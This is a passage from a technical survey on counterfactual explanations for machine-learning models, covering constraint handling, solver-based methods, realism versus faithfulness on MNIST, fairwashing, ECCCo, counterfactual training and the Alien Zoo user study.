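With a penalty weight of 0.2, the search returns the forbidden emoji. A weight of 0.5 prevents this here, but not for another campaign whose nearest permitted counterfactual is at a distance of 0.8. A hard constraint excludes the emoji in both campaigns. If no permitted counterfactual exists, the customer gets no answer under the hard constraint but still gets the forbidden emoji under the penalty.

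A weight larger than any possible distance works for a rule that a candidate either breaks or doesn't, provided the search finds the true minimum. For a linear relation, however, such a large weight would push every counterfactual exactly onto the line, where few real records lie.

In DANCE's formulas, the penalty for one broken relation is small because the plausibility term is averaged over all features, of which the email campaigns have 18. If a change to one feature misses a linear relation by the full range of a scaled feature, the loss rises by 1/18. Changing a second feature to repair the relation also adds 1/18, through the sparsity term. With equal weights, the two options add about the same loss, and the proximity term can make breaking the relation the lower-loss option. Probability tables can give larger penalties. A combination with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9/18, or about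 0.38. The penalty is infinite only when the probability is exactly zero, and smoothing the tables, a common step, removes the zeros.

FCx, by Markou and colleagues, uses both approaches. They describe the rule that age must not decrease as a hard constraint, but the method enforces it with a penalty of max(0, old age − new age), so some counterfactuals break the rule. Race never changes, because the method copies it from the original input into every counterfactual.

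### Letting a solver enforce the rules

Integer programming can enforce a rule exactly. It describes a problem by linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let *b* be 1 if a campaign goes to business clients and *e* be 1 if its subject line has an emoji. The rule against emojis is then

$$b+e\le 1$$

If both are 1, the sum is 2, and the solver discards the candidate whatever its distance.

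The model has to become part of the same set of inequalities. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey, explain how a method called OCEAN does this for models made of many decision trees:

1. One unit of flow enters each tree at the root.
2. At every branch, the flow goes left or right, and the counterfactual's feature values must agree with the direction.
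3. The leaves that the flow reaches determine the score of each class, and the desired class must have the highest.
4. Further inequalities state the domain's rules and keep out records that look like outliers.
5. The solver minimises the cost of the changes subject to all of this.

If the solver finishes, its answer is provably the smallest change that obeys every rule. If no change obeys every rule, the solver can prove that too. DANCE's search can't prove either, because it stops after a limited number of trials.

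A related method, MACE, uses a logic solver to check whether a valid and permitted input exists within a given distance, then narrows the distance step by step. Vidal and Ferry also report on a comparison of four types of solver for tree models. Constraint programming was the most versatile, while MaxSAT did best when each tree casts a single vote. All these methods need the model's internal structure in a form the solver can use. The problem is also hard in general, so large models can take too long. But the best integer-programming solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware.

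*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lets users add and remove linear rules while they explore a decision tree. Suppose the tree puts a case in class 0 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is below 5 and in class 1 otherwise, and the factual is (2, 2). If the user fixes *x*₁, the tool can return all the answers, *x*₂ ≥ 3, instead of one point. For other kinds of model, it uses a decision tree that imitates the model. The answer then obeys the user's rules exactly, but it may not be valid for the model itself if the imitation is poor near the factual.

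Answer set programming handles rules in words more naturally. The programmer writes facts and if-then rules, and a solver finds the situations that satisfy them all. A rule that husbands are married could be

`married(X) :- husband(X).`

where ":-" means "if". Dasgupta, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *CFGs*, use such rules to plan a route to a counterfactual, and every state along the way must satisfy all of them. In their example from German credit data, a man first extends his loan beyond seven months, which isn't enough, and then opens a bank account with more than 1,000 marks in it.

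A related system in *Causally Constrained Counterfactual Generation using ASP* (Dasgupta, Shakerin and colleagues, 2024) averaged between 14 milliseconds and 3.9 seconds per counterfactual, depending on the data set and the learning algorithm. The models it explains are themselves sets of rules, and they used no more than 16 features.

A method can also build the dependence into the way it makes changes, as Artelt and Hammer do with their correlation matrix. In their example from the Iris data, which has four measurements per flower, the method changes the first measurement when it ignores the correlations and the fourth when it includes them. The correlation between the third and fourth, petal length and petal width, is about 0.96 in the raw data, but their estimate is only 0.17 because they chose an estimation method that shrinks correlations towards zero. The method therefore exactly enforces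 a relation that is much weaker than the real one.

### How rules change the reasons for a decision

Rules also affect the sufficient reasons that Gorji and Rubin study, which are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee a model's output. Both models below use two features, whether a person is pregnant and whether the person is a woman, with the rule that only women are pregnant. The first model follows an example by Gorji and Rubin, and the second follows one in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024).

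| Pregnant | Woman | First model: yes if both answers agree | Second model: yes if not pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Impossible | Impossible |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose the first model outputs yes for a man who isn't pregnant. Without the rule, the reason must include both features, because the model would output no for a pregnant man. The rule excludes that case, so being a man is enough.

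The second model's decision depends only on pregnancy, and it is yes for the same man. Without the rule, the only minimal reason for this decision is that he isn't pregnant. With the rule, being a man is also a minimal reason, because it guarantees that he isn't pregnant. This second reason is logically correct but misleading, because the model doesn't use sex.

A single decision can have many such extra reasons. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a model uses one feature, which is 1 exactly when enough of the other features are 1. With 21 features in total, one decision has 184,756 extra reasons. They propose keeping only the reasons that cover the most possible inputs. "Not pregnant" covers men as well as women who aren't pregnant, while "man" covers only men, so this rule removes the misleading reason "man".

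The rule has the opposite effect on counterfactuals, making them longer. Changing only "pregnant" would turn the second model's yes into a no, but it would describe a pregnant man, so under the rule both features have to change. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) prove in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that rules can shorten the reasons for a decision but can never shorten the list of features that must change to reverse it. For boosted-tree models on the Adult census data, rules reduced the average size of the smallest reason from 5.02 features to 2.84 and increased the average size of the smallest set of changes from 1.10 features to 2.13. Ordinary counterfactuals there were short largely because they could use inputs that the rules exclude.

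Constraints can rule out some counterfactuals. In an example by Yu and colleagues, a model determines whether the sum of three features, each 0 or 1, is odd. Without constraints, changing any one feature reverses the output. If the first two features must be equal, they can only change together, which leaves the output the same, so the output depends only on the third feature.

Excluding impossible inputs can make reasons harder to compute. Cooper and Amgoud compare the computation needed for *n* features with that needed for a less demanding approach that checks only *m* recorded cases.

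| Type of reason | Checking a proposed reason | Finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, with no rules | A limited number of calls to a logic solver | A limited number of calls to a logic solver |
| Covers the most possible inputs | Π₂ᴾ-complete | At most *n* such checks |
| Minimal, on recorded cases only | About *mn*² steps | About *mn*² steps |
| Covers the most recorded cases | About *m*²*n* steps | About *m*²*n*² steps |

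Even without rules, checking whether particular feature values guarantee an output is co-NP-complete. One counterexample refutes the guarantee, but no known method can confirm it quickly in every case. Π₂ᴾ-complete problems are believed to be even harder. The check here has to rule out every more general reason, and each may require its own search for a counterexample.

Using only recorded cases avoids these searches but can produce reasons that contradict each other. If the records include mice and eagles, "it feeds its young milk" may explain why a mouse is a mammal, and "it lays eggs" may explain why an eagle is not. These reasons conflict for a platypus, which does both.

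### Who writes the rules

The effect of a missing rule depends on the method. An integer program with a missing rule permits too many inputs. The answer set system that Dasgupta and colleagues use can exclude too many, because it treats "if" as "if and only if". For example, if a programmer writes that husbands are married but forgets to add that wives are too, the system rules out married women.

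A loan example by Dasgupta and colleagues has a gap of the first kind. An applicant has more than $10,000 of debt, $40,000 in the bank and a credit score of 599. The system treats his score as something he can't change directly, so it recommends clearing his debt, which raises the score to 620, and increasing his balance to $60,000. But no rule links the debt to the balance. If he pays off the debt from his account, he needs more than $30,000 of new money to reach $60,000, while the list of changes implies he needs only $20,000.

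Experts can also be wrong. Even the standard example of a safe rule, that a man cannot be pregnant, has exceptions. A transgender man can be pregnant, and a system that enforced the rule would treat his record as an error.

When an expert's arrow contradicts a learned one, DANCE keeps the expert's and deletes the other, so a marketer's mistaken belief about her audience overrides the data. Experts can also contradict each other. If their rules are hard constraints that can't all hold, a solver reports that no solution exists, and someone can look for the conflict. If the rules are expressed as penalties, the search returns a compromise that breaks one of them, and the user may not notice.

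Learning the rules from data saves the experts' time. Yu and colleagues used a solver to find if-then rules that hold without exception in the training records. On new records, the rules were about 99% accurate on average. But the solver found an average of 1,964 rules per data set, with rule length limited to five. If each of 2,000 rules fails for 1% of new records, a new record breaks 20 of them on average, and a method that enforces them all would reject many real people as impossible. The failures may be concentrated in a few unusual records, but then the people with those records are the most likely to be wrongly excluded.

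*RealAC* (2025) needs no explicit rules. It keeps the mutual information between each pair of features close to its value in the data. Mutual information measures how strongly two features are related but not in which direction, so it can be the same whether credit limits rise or fall with income. Looking only at pairs can also miss a rule that involves three features.

Explicit rules have the advantage that people can read them. Yu and colleagues find out which rules an explanation relies on by removing them one at a time and checking whether the explanation still holds. One of their examples uses the rule that a man who doesn't live in a family is separated. The rule is true of the six census records in the example, but a reader can see that it leaves out bachelors.

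## Handwritten digits: realistic counterfactuals that misdescribe the model

Keeping counterfactuals realistic can hide how a model behaves. If the model changes its answer for an input that could never occur, a search limited to realistic inputs will miss that change. Handwritten digits show the problem clearly because anyone can tell whether an image looks like a real seven.

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, stores each one as 28 by 28 grey pixels, so an image has 784 features. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues trained a simple neural network that classified more than 90% of the test images correctly. They then used three methods to turn a nine into a seven.

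The method of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original nine. A method by Schut and colleagues, which changes pixels until the model is confident, returned what looks like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the codes of a variational autoencoder, returned a much more convincing seven. The network gave each image a very high probability of being a seven, so all three are valid counterfactuals.

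The shape of REVISE's seven comes from the autoencoder, which learned from real digits what sevens look like. It could produce much the same seven for a very different classifier, as long as that classifier also labelled it a seven. Someone who saw only this image might conclude that the network recognises sevens by their shape, and would not learn that it also classifies a barely altered nine as a seven.

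This mistake is easier to make with better generators. According to *FiRe* (2026), diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, have become a major tool for image counterfactuals. One method, ACE, starts from an adversarial change and uses a diffusion model to turn it into one that a person can recognise. The result is easier to understand, but it no longer shows how small a change was enough to change the model's prediction. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) also warns that explanations from generators often don't match how the model makes decisions.

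### Why an invisible change can be enough

Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a linear model gives each pixel a weight of about 0.1, positive or negative. Changing one pixel from black to white moves the score by only 0.1. Changing 400 pixels by 0.02 each, in the direction of their weights, moves it by 0.8, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

Researchers disagree about why trained networks are so sensitive. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews several theories. One is that adversarial examples lie where data are rare, so the network never learned what to do there. Another is that networks use faint patterns that help predict the digit but people don't use.

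The barely altered nine is more informative if the second theory is right, because the network then uses the same faint patterns on ordinary images, and the counterfactual shows something about how it classifies them. If the first theory is right, the counterfactual shows only how the network behaves on inputs it seldom receives unless someone creates them on purpose.

### What separates a counterfactual from an adversarial example

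A search for adversarial examples can use the same formula as a search for counterfactuals, so Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) derives conditions under which popular methods for finding the two are equivalent, and limits on how much their results can differ when those conditions do not hold.

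Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples still differ, because only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. In Freiesleben's example, a classifier that is always right has no adversarial examples. It still has counterfactuals, since for any image of a three there is a closest image that it correctly classifies as a nine.

The second difference is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough to serve the attacker. Freiesleben's reason is that any unnecessary change can look like a cause. Suppose two altered versions of a woman's loan application would both succeed, and they differ only in that one also changes her gender to male. If the bank shows her that version, she will think her gender mattered, even if the model ignores it.

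By these definitions, the barely altered nine is an adversarial example, because it is still a nine. It is also a counterfactual if no closer image changes the output. REVISE's image is neither, because it looks like a seven and much closer images also change the output. Freiesleben would call it an alternative, which can still be useful. It is a counterfactual under the looser definition that most methods in this field use. An image that shows no digit has no correct label, so it can't be an adversarial example, but it can be a counterfactual.

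The distinction matters in practice because different people look for each kind. In one of Freiesleben's examples, a postal service reads digits automatically and pays the sender €5 whenever a letter goes to the wrong address. Its engineers might look at how a six has to change to become a five and find that the line at the lower left matters most, which would reassure them. A fraudster would look for a zero that the system reads as a five because of stray dots around it.

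Loan applications can have adversarial examples too. In another of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. But closest counterfactuals are misclassified less often in tabular data than in images. He attributes this partly to the simpler dependence between features in tabular data, which often still holds after one or two features change, and partly to models that handle unfamiliar inputs better.

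### Two models that agree on every real applicant

Whoever builds a model can also use unrealistic inputs to steer its explanations. The invented lender's model approves applicants whose score, twice the income plus the credit limit, is at least £9,100. Suppose the lender adds to this score a bonus of £10 for every pound by which the limit exceeds income plus £200. No recorded applicant gets the bonus, so the original and modified models make the same decision about all of them.

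| For the applicant with £2,500 of each | Original model | Model with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual | Income £3,300, limit £2,500 | Income £2,500, limit £2,828 |
| Distance from factual | 1.6 | 0.66 |
| Data-supported counterfactual | Income £3,100, limit £2,900 | Income £3,100, limit £2,900 |

The closest counterfactual used to raise her income, and now it raises her credit limit instead. A lender could hide the influence of race or sex in the same way. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar general result for several attribution methods and reduces the problem by projecting explanations onto the data manifold.

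Shapley values have the same weakness when they rely on artificial inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that decide real cases entirely by a sensitive feature, such as racial background, but behave differently on other inputs, so the feature gets no credit. The distortion can also be unintentional. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label images with many random black pixels as dogs. If a method explains a photo of a dog by blacking out pixels, its result will partly reflect this tendency. Wäldchen and colleagues list counterfactuals among the explanations open to deliberate manipulation of this kind, which is one reason they trained their Connect Four network on partly hidden boards.

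This is a good argument for feasibility constraints, since the data-supported counterfactual is the same for both of the lender's models. But the steered explanation is still true, because the model with the bonus will approve the applicant if she persuades a card company to raise her limit by £328. An auditor would want to know that, and would miss it if she searched only in regions supported by the data. Someone also has to supply the constraint, and a bank that trains the generator itself could use it to steer the explanations instead.

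### ECCCo: the classifier as its own generator

Altmeyer and colleagues try to make counterfactuals realistic only to the extent that the model distinguishes realistic inputs from unrealistic ones. They call a counterfactual plausible if it could come from the real distribution of the target class, and faithful if it could come from the distribution the model has learned for that class. Their method, ECCCo, does not need a separate model of the data.

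A classifier for digits computes a raw score for each of the ten digits and converts these scores into probabilities. ECCCo takes the negative of the raw score for the target digit as the energy of an image. If *y'* is the target and *s* its score, the energy and the distribution it defines are

$$\mathcal{E}(x\mid y')=-s_{y'}(x)\qquad p_\theta(x\mid y')\propto e^{-\mathcal{E}(x\mid y')}$$

Images with low energy are therefore typical sevens by the classifier's own standard, whatever they look like to a person. The second ingredient is the classifier's uncertainty, which ECCCo measures by conformal prediction:

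1. Run the classifier on labelled images that it did not see in training, and score how badly its output fits each correct label.
2. Choose a cut-off that most of these scores meet, such as 95% of them.
3. For a new image, list every digit whose score would meet the cut-off.

A list with only one digit means that the classifier is fairly sure, while a long list means that it is not. ECCCo uses a smooth version of the length of this list as a penalty, Ω, and minimises

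$$\ell\bigl(f(x'),y'\bigr)+\lambda_1\,d(x,x')+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{E}(x'\mid y')+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

The first two terms come from Wachter and colleagues. The third moves the image towards what the classifier has learned as typical of the target, and the fourth moves it away from images the classifier classifies with low confidence.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers draw samples from the distribution that the classifier has learned. They start from random noise and repeatedly take a small step that lowers the energy, adding a little new noise *r* each time:

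$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x\mathcal{E}(x_j\mid y')+\epsilon\,r_j$$

A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance to these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance to real records of the target class.

### What the tests of ECCCo found

The results are clearest for records of Californian house prices. Altmeyer and colleagues compared groups of ordinary neural networks with groups of joint energy models, which learn both to classify inputs and to generate realistic ones. Lower numbers are better. ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that limits the search to the main directions in which the data vary.

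| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

REVISE's counterfactuals look equally plausible for ordinary networks and joint energy models, so they can't be used to tell which kind of model has learned what realistic records look like. ECCCo's are much less plausible for the ordinary networks than for the joint energy models. For the latter, REVISE is about as faithful as ECCCo, which suggests that realism and faithfulness conflict mainly when the model is poor.

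The results on digits give the weakest support. For the simple network, unfaithfulness ranged only from 0.243 for ECCCo to 0.248 for REVISE, and ECCCo's images were less plausible than those from the method of Wachter and colleagues, with implausibility scores of 0.420 and 0.344. For LeNet-5, a better network, ECCCo and REVISE both had an unfaithfulness of 0.248. The reason may be that samples from such a network look like noise, so all images of digits would differ from them by about the same amount.

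The measure also favours ECCCo, because ECCCo lowers the same energy that produces the samples. This energy depends on more than the classifier's predictions. Suppose two networks distinguish only sevens from nines. One gives an image a raw score of 2 for seven and 0 for nine, and the other gives it 7 and 5. Both assign a probability of 88% to seven, since only the difference between the scores counts, but the energies for seven are −2 and −7. A network could add the same amount to all of an image's scores, and vary that amount from image to image, without changing any prediction. ECCCo would then return different counterfactuals. Ordinary training does not determine this amount, so it is debatable how much an ordinary classifier has learned of the distribution that ECCCo uses.

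Like REVISE, ECCCo needs the model's gradients, and it generally changes inputs more than the method of Wachter and colleagues does.

### Definitions that require realism

Some researchers treat realism as part of describing a model correctly. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) requires both a plausible change and a strong, robust response from the classifier. Most generator-based methods ensure only that the change is plausible, so they may return a realistic change that flips the output for some incidental reason.

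*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) counts a counterfactual as faithful only if it is a realistic image, similar realistic images get the same output, and the change points straight across the decision boundary. No one can check this directly for images, so the test measures how many counterfactuals also flip the output of a retrained copy of the model. This filters out counterfactuals that depend on accidents of one training run. But if the model in use has a flaw that the copy lacks, a counterfactual that exposes the flaw will fail the test.

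### Training the model to have plausible counterfactuals

In his dissertation, Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, argues that a narrow focus on plausibility can lead people to trust models that don't deserve it. If a model's faithful counterfactuals are implausible, one can instead change the model. He and three co-authors do this in *Counterfactual Training*, which repeats the following steps while a network learns:

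1. Pick some training records and a random target class for each.
2. Search for a counterfactual with the current network, usually by a version of ECCCo without the uncertainty penalty.
3. Save an early stage of each search, before any feature has changed by more than a small amount, as an adversarial example.
4. Update the network using the ordinary records, the finished counterfactuals and the adversarial examples.

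The training loss is

$$\ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\lambda_{1}\bigl[\mathcal{E}(x^+\mid y')-\mathcal{E}(x'\mid y')\bigr]+\lambda_{2}\,\ell\bigl(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y\bigr)+\lambda_{3}R$$

The second term lowers the energy of a real record *x⁺* from the target class and raises that of the counterfactual *x'*. While the counterfactuals differ from real records, the network learns to treat them as less typical, so the next search has to produce different ones. Once they resemble real records, the two effects cancel out. The third term trains the network to keep the original label *y* for the barely changed inputs, and *R* keeps the energies from growing too large.

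The researchers compared this with ordinary training on nine data sets, the first four artificial. They measured implausibility both by the counterfactuals' average distance to real records and by how much the whole set of counterfactuals differs from the real records. Positive numbers are reductions, and an asterisk marks statistically significant ones.

| Data set | Reduction in average distance | Reduction in difference between sets |
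|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | 26.3%* | 51.3%* |
| Overlapping clusters | −1.9% | −27.7% |
| Circles | 58.9%* | 93.8%* |
| Moons | 19.6%* | 8.0% |
| Adult census data | 0.2% | 34.4%* |
| Californian house prices | 10.7%* | 63.1%* |
| Credit card defaults | 10.1%* | 50.4%* |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7%* | 24.8%* |
| MNIST digits | 6.4%* | −70.3% |

Only the overlapping clusters showed no significant gain on either measure. For the digits, the second measure is too noisy to be useful, with a standard error of 218 percentage points. The printed examples are more informative, because the digits from the new network are recognisable, unlike those from the ordinary one.

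These figures count only valid counterfactuals. With the new training, the share of searches that reached the target class fell from 99% to 68% on the Adult data and from 100% to 72% on the credit card data, so some of the gain on these datasets may come from excluding difficult cases. The researchers expect longer searches to recover some of the lost counterfactuals, and argue that those lost often required only small changes to the input but were implausible.

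Tests with altered inputs suggest that the training removes odd behaviour from the model instead of just hiding it. When the researchers slightly changed the test inputs to cause errors, the ordinary networks' accuracy sometimes fell almost to zero, while the new networks' accuracy fell much less. On unaltered inputs from the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, the new network was substantially less accurate than the ordinary one. The researchers suspect that the ordinary network's higher accuracy there depended on meaningless associations.

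They also tried using REVISE to generate counterfactuals during training. Plausibility usually improved less and was more likely to get worse. This supports the objection to outside generators, because a network can't learn much about its own mistakes from images that mostly reflect what an autoencoder has learned.

### Five methods tested on every target class

Most tests on images pick one target class per image, such as seven for an image of a nine. In *Does Target Class Matter?* (2026), Kareem, Bosman and colleagues tried every possible target for 100 images per model, using nine network designs in all. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes.

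Of the five methods, alibi-CF roughly follows the method of Wachter and colleagues, and alibi-Proto-CF also pulls the image towards a typical example of the target class. The other three search the codes of a generative adversarial network, whose generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. PIECE, one of these three, changes the features that would be unusual in the target class.

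| Method | MNIST: all targets | MNIST: images with any success | CIFAR-10: all targets | CIFAR-10: images with any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 68.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Min-Edit | 61.7% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| PIECE | 27.2% | 78.8% | 75.5% | 99.0% |
| alibi-CF | 60.6% | 76.6% | 91.7% | 100% |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 67.2% | 100% | 65.8% | 100% |

A test that lets each method choose its target would therefore make most methods look nearly perfect. PIECE turned a four into a nine in 57% of attempts but a seven into a six in only 9%. Many failures occurred because the search ran out of time, and others came from overly restrictive search settings or errors in the published code.

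Kareem and colleagues also compared measures of plausibility. One, IM1, measures whether an autoencoder trained on the target class reproduces the image better than one trained on the original class. Another is the average similarity to real images of the target class. The rank correlation between the two was 0.01 on MNIST and −0.07 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, alibi-Proto-CF ranked first by IM1 and last by similarity. The same researchers introduced IM1 and alibi-Proto-CF, and both rely on autoencoders, which may explain the good IM1 score.

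The study adds a third measure, Moran's index, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. It is near 1 for smooth areas, 0 for random noise and −1 for a checkerboard. The index can detect obvious artefacts, but not an invisible change to a nine, because the changed image is as smooth as the original. On MNIST, alibi-CF scored 0.68 and the three methods with a generator scored 0.69 or 0.70, although alibi-CF had changed the images far less.

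None of these measures concerns faithfulness. Kareem and colleagues note that faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows what the correct explanation of a trained network would be.

### Choosing a counterfactual for the purpose

If the postal service wants to know how easily someone could fool its system, it needs the closest counterfactuals, even if they are unrealistic. A convincingly redrawn digit would hide the danger if a change that nobody can see is enough to fool the system. A developer who wants to find out what the network has learned to treat as a seven needs a faithful counterfactual. If that counterfactual looks implausible, it reveals something about the model and doesn't mean that the method failed.

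A refused applicant mainly needs advice that works, whether or not it came from an outside generator. The bank can give her that advice, but it should not present a plausible counterfactual to a regulator as evidence that its model decides sensibly. The regulator can learn more by comparing the plausible counterfactual with the closest one. When the two are far apart, as with the nine and the seven, the model's output depends on something other than what the plausible one shows.

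Some people want to change the outcome itself rather than the model's prediction of it. *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient will have a stroke, but would not have predicted one if her body-mass index were 27 instead of 33. She wants to lower her risk of stroke, and even a faithful and plausible counterfactual can't show whether losing weight would do that.

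## The Alien Zoo experiment: do people learn more from plausible counterfactuals?

Most arguments for feasible counterfactuals assume that they are more useful to people, but researchers seldom test this. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja et al., 2024) cites a survey of 100 studies of counterfactual methods. Only 21% of the studies included a test with users, and only 7% used one to compare methods.

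Kuhl and colleagues knew of no earlier user study that had directly tested whether plausibility helps. They expected it to help, but found the opposite.

### How the game worked

In November 2021, the researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person played a zookeeper who had to work out what to feed a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, the player chose up to six leaves of each of five plants, and the pack then grew or shrank. Everyone received $4, and the ten best players received another $2.

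The pack's growth rate rose with the number of leaves of plant 2, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect. A decision tree learned this rule from examples, and its predictions determined what happened to the pack.

After every second round, players saw their last two choices and, for each, a counterfactual choice that would have given a better result. Half the players got the closest counterfactual. The other half got a case from the tree's training data, which the researchers treated as plausible because it had been recorded. An earlier study, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), found that closest counterfactuals helped players of this game more than no explanation did.

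Kuhl and colleagues reasoned that players who kept seeing typical examples would form a more accurate picture of the data. They predicted that these players would build larger packs, decide faster, have a better idea of which plants mattered and find the feedback more useful. Both groups saw feedback in the same format, so the researchers expected them to understand it equally well, and used this as a check that the groups were comparable.

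### What the players learned

The researchers excluded 26 people under rules they had set in advance. Twelve gave uniformly positive or negative survey answers, five failed both attention checks, four kept repeating a choice that wasn't working, three missed a trick question and two played too fast. This left 40 players in the closest group and 34 in the other.

| Measure | Closest | From training data | *p* |
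|---|---|---|---|
| Pack size in round 11 | Larger by 0.69 standard deviations | | 0.012 |
| Pack size in round 12 | Larger by 1.10 standard deviations | | <0.001 |
| Decision time | No clear difference | | 0.630 |
| Correct answers on which plants matter, of 5 | 2.85 | 3.21 | 0.255 |
| Correct answers on which plants don't, of 5 | 3.13 | 3.18 | 0.643 |
| Feedback helped me | 3.70 | 3.64 | 0.968 |
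| I could use the feedback | 3.78 | 3.61 | 0.513 |
| Feedback would help others | 3.75 | 3.65 | 0.631 |

The closest group's packs grew faster over the game (F(11, 792) = 2.12, *p* = 0.017), but the effect was small (partial η² = 0.029). The groups differed significantly only in the last two rounds, and the difference over the whole game was not significant (*p* = 0.112). Kuhl and colleagues call for a larger study to confirm the result.

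Players also answered two questions about the plants, and guessing would give 2.5 correct answers on each. The closest group had fed their aliens better, but they did not do significantly better than guessing when naming the plants that mattered. The group with training cases beat guessing on both questions. As in the first RACCER study, the players' opinions of the feedback did not show which kind had helped more.

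### A test of distance, not of impossible advice

The study's full data set contained every combination of plants equally often. The features were therefore independent, and there were no missing combinations for a plausibility constraint to rule out. To make the two kinds of counterfactual differ, the researchers trained the tree on a sample of 10,922 rows from about 3.3 million. If the sample was random, it contained about 28% of the 32,768 combinations, and the rest were missing by chance.

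A counterfactual from this sample was no more realistic than any other. It was usually just farther away, as this invented example shows.

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 | Plant 4 | Plant 5 | Leaves changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's choice | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | |
| Closest counterfactual | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Counterfactual from the sample | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The closest counterfactual shows the player that two more leaves of plant 5 would have changed the outcome. The recorded one also changes plants 1 and 3, which have no effect, so she can't tell which change mattered. Participants in the study by Olson and colleagues who saw real Space Invaders frames had the same difficulty.

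Plausible counterfactuals might help because typical examples can teach players which combinations are common and which are rare. In this game all combinations were equally common, so that reason did not apply either. The study is good evidence that extra distance makes a counterfactual harder to learn from. It can't show whether an applicant learns more from a distant but possible counterfactual than from a near but impossible one.

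Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge that every change in the game was feasible and that the features were independent, unlike a bank customer's income and savings. The first claim may have a small exception, because the number of combinations implies eight possible amounts of each plant, but players could choose only seven, from zero to six leaves. If the program did not remove the eighth amount from its suggestions, some players may have seen a diet they could not choose.

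### Psychological and computed plausibility

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the closest counterfactuals may have seemed more plausible to the players. Psychologists define plausibility in several ways. For Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, an alternative event is plausible if it is easy to imagine. Others tie plausibility to probability or to how well an event fits what a person already knows. Another view draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed counterfactuals by comparing the actual world with the most similar worlds in which things went differently. In experiments, people have found alternatives more plausible the more similar they seemed to what really happened.

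Computed plausibility resembles the view based on probability, because it depends on whether a case is in the data or in a dense region of it. A new player doesn't know what aliens usually eat, so she can't judge a diet by how common it is, but she can see how much it differs from her own choice. By that standard, the closest counterfactual is the more plausible one.

This explanation is reasonable but untested, because the survey did not ask players how plausible or similar the counterfactuals seemed. The researchers also mention that a near miss may motivate people more, and that large differences may be harder to take in. Either could produce the same result even if players did not judge plausibility at all.

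People who know a subject may judge a counterfactual by how typical it is. Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing Users’ Reality*, designed a method for generating coherent counterfactuals and tested it on house prices. Participants judged whether each house was real or computed and whether it suited the explanation. The results suggest that they found the method's counterfactuals coherent and suitable. *User-centric explainable AI*, a later version of the work, describes a coherent counterfactual as one that presents a realistic or typical situation.

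However, an exploratory survey in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) found no general preference for methods that did more to ensure plausible or actionable results. Participants decided for themselves what made an explanation satisfying, so they may have judged by different standards.

### How people rate impossible suggestions

*Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations* (Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden, 2022) compared a method like that of Wachter and colleagues with CARE, which keeps counterfactuals near recorded cases, changes related features together and obeys limits on what may change. In this study, race and gender were fixed and age could not decrease.

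Participants read about Charlie, who a model predicted would either earn under $50,000 or fail a school course. They then rated each method's suggestions on questions such as whether Charlie could realistically follow them. Of 135 participants, 113 preferred CARE.

This does not show that they preferred CARE because it was more feasible. Everyone saw CARE first, and it gave five suggestions while the other method gave one. The results for the two data sets are more informative:

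| | School course | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 69 |
| Typical flaw of the Wachter-style method | Often changed only age, making Charlie younger | Often changed only age, making Charlie older |
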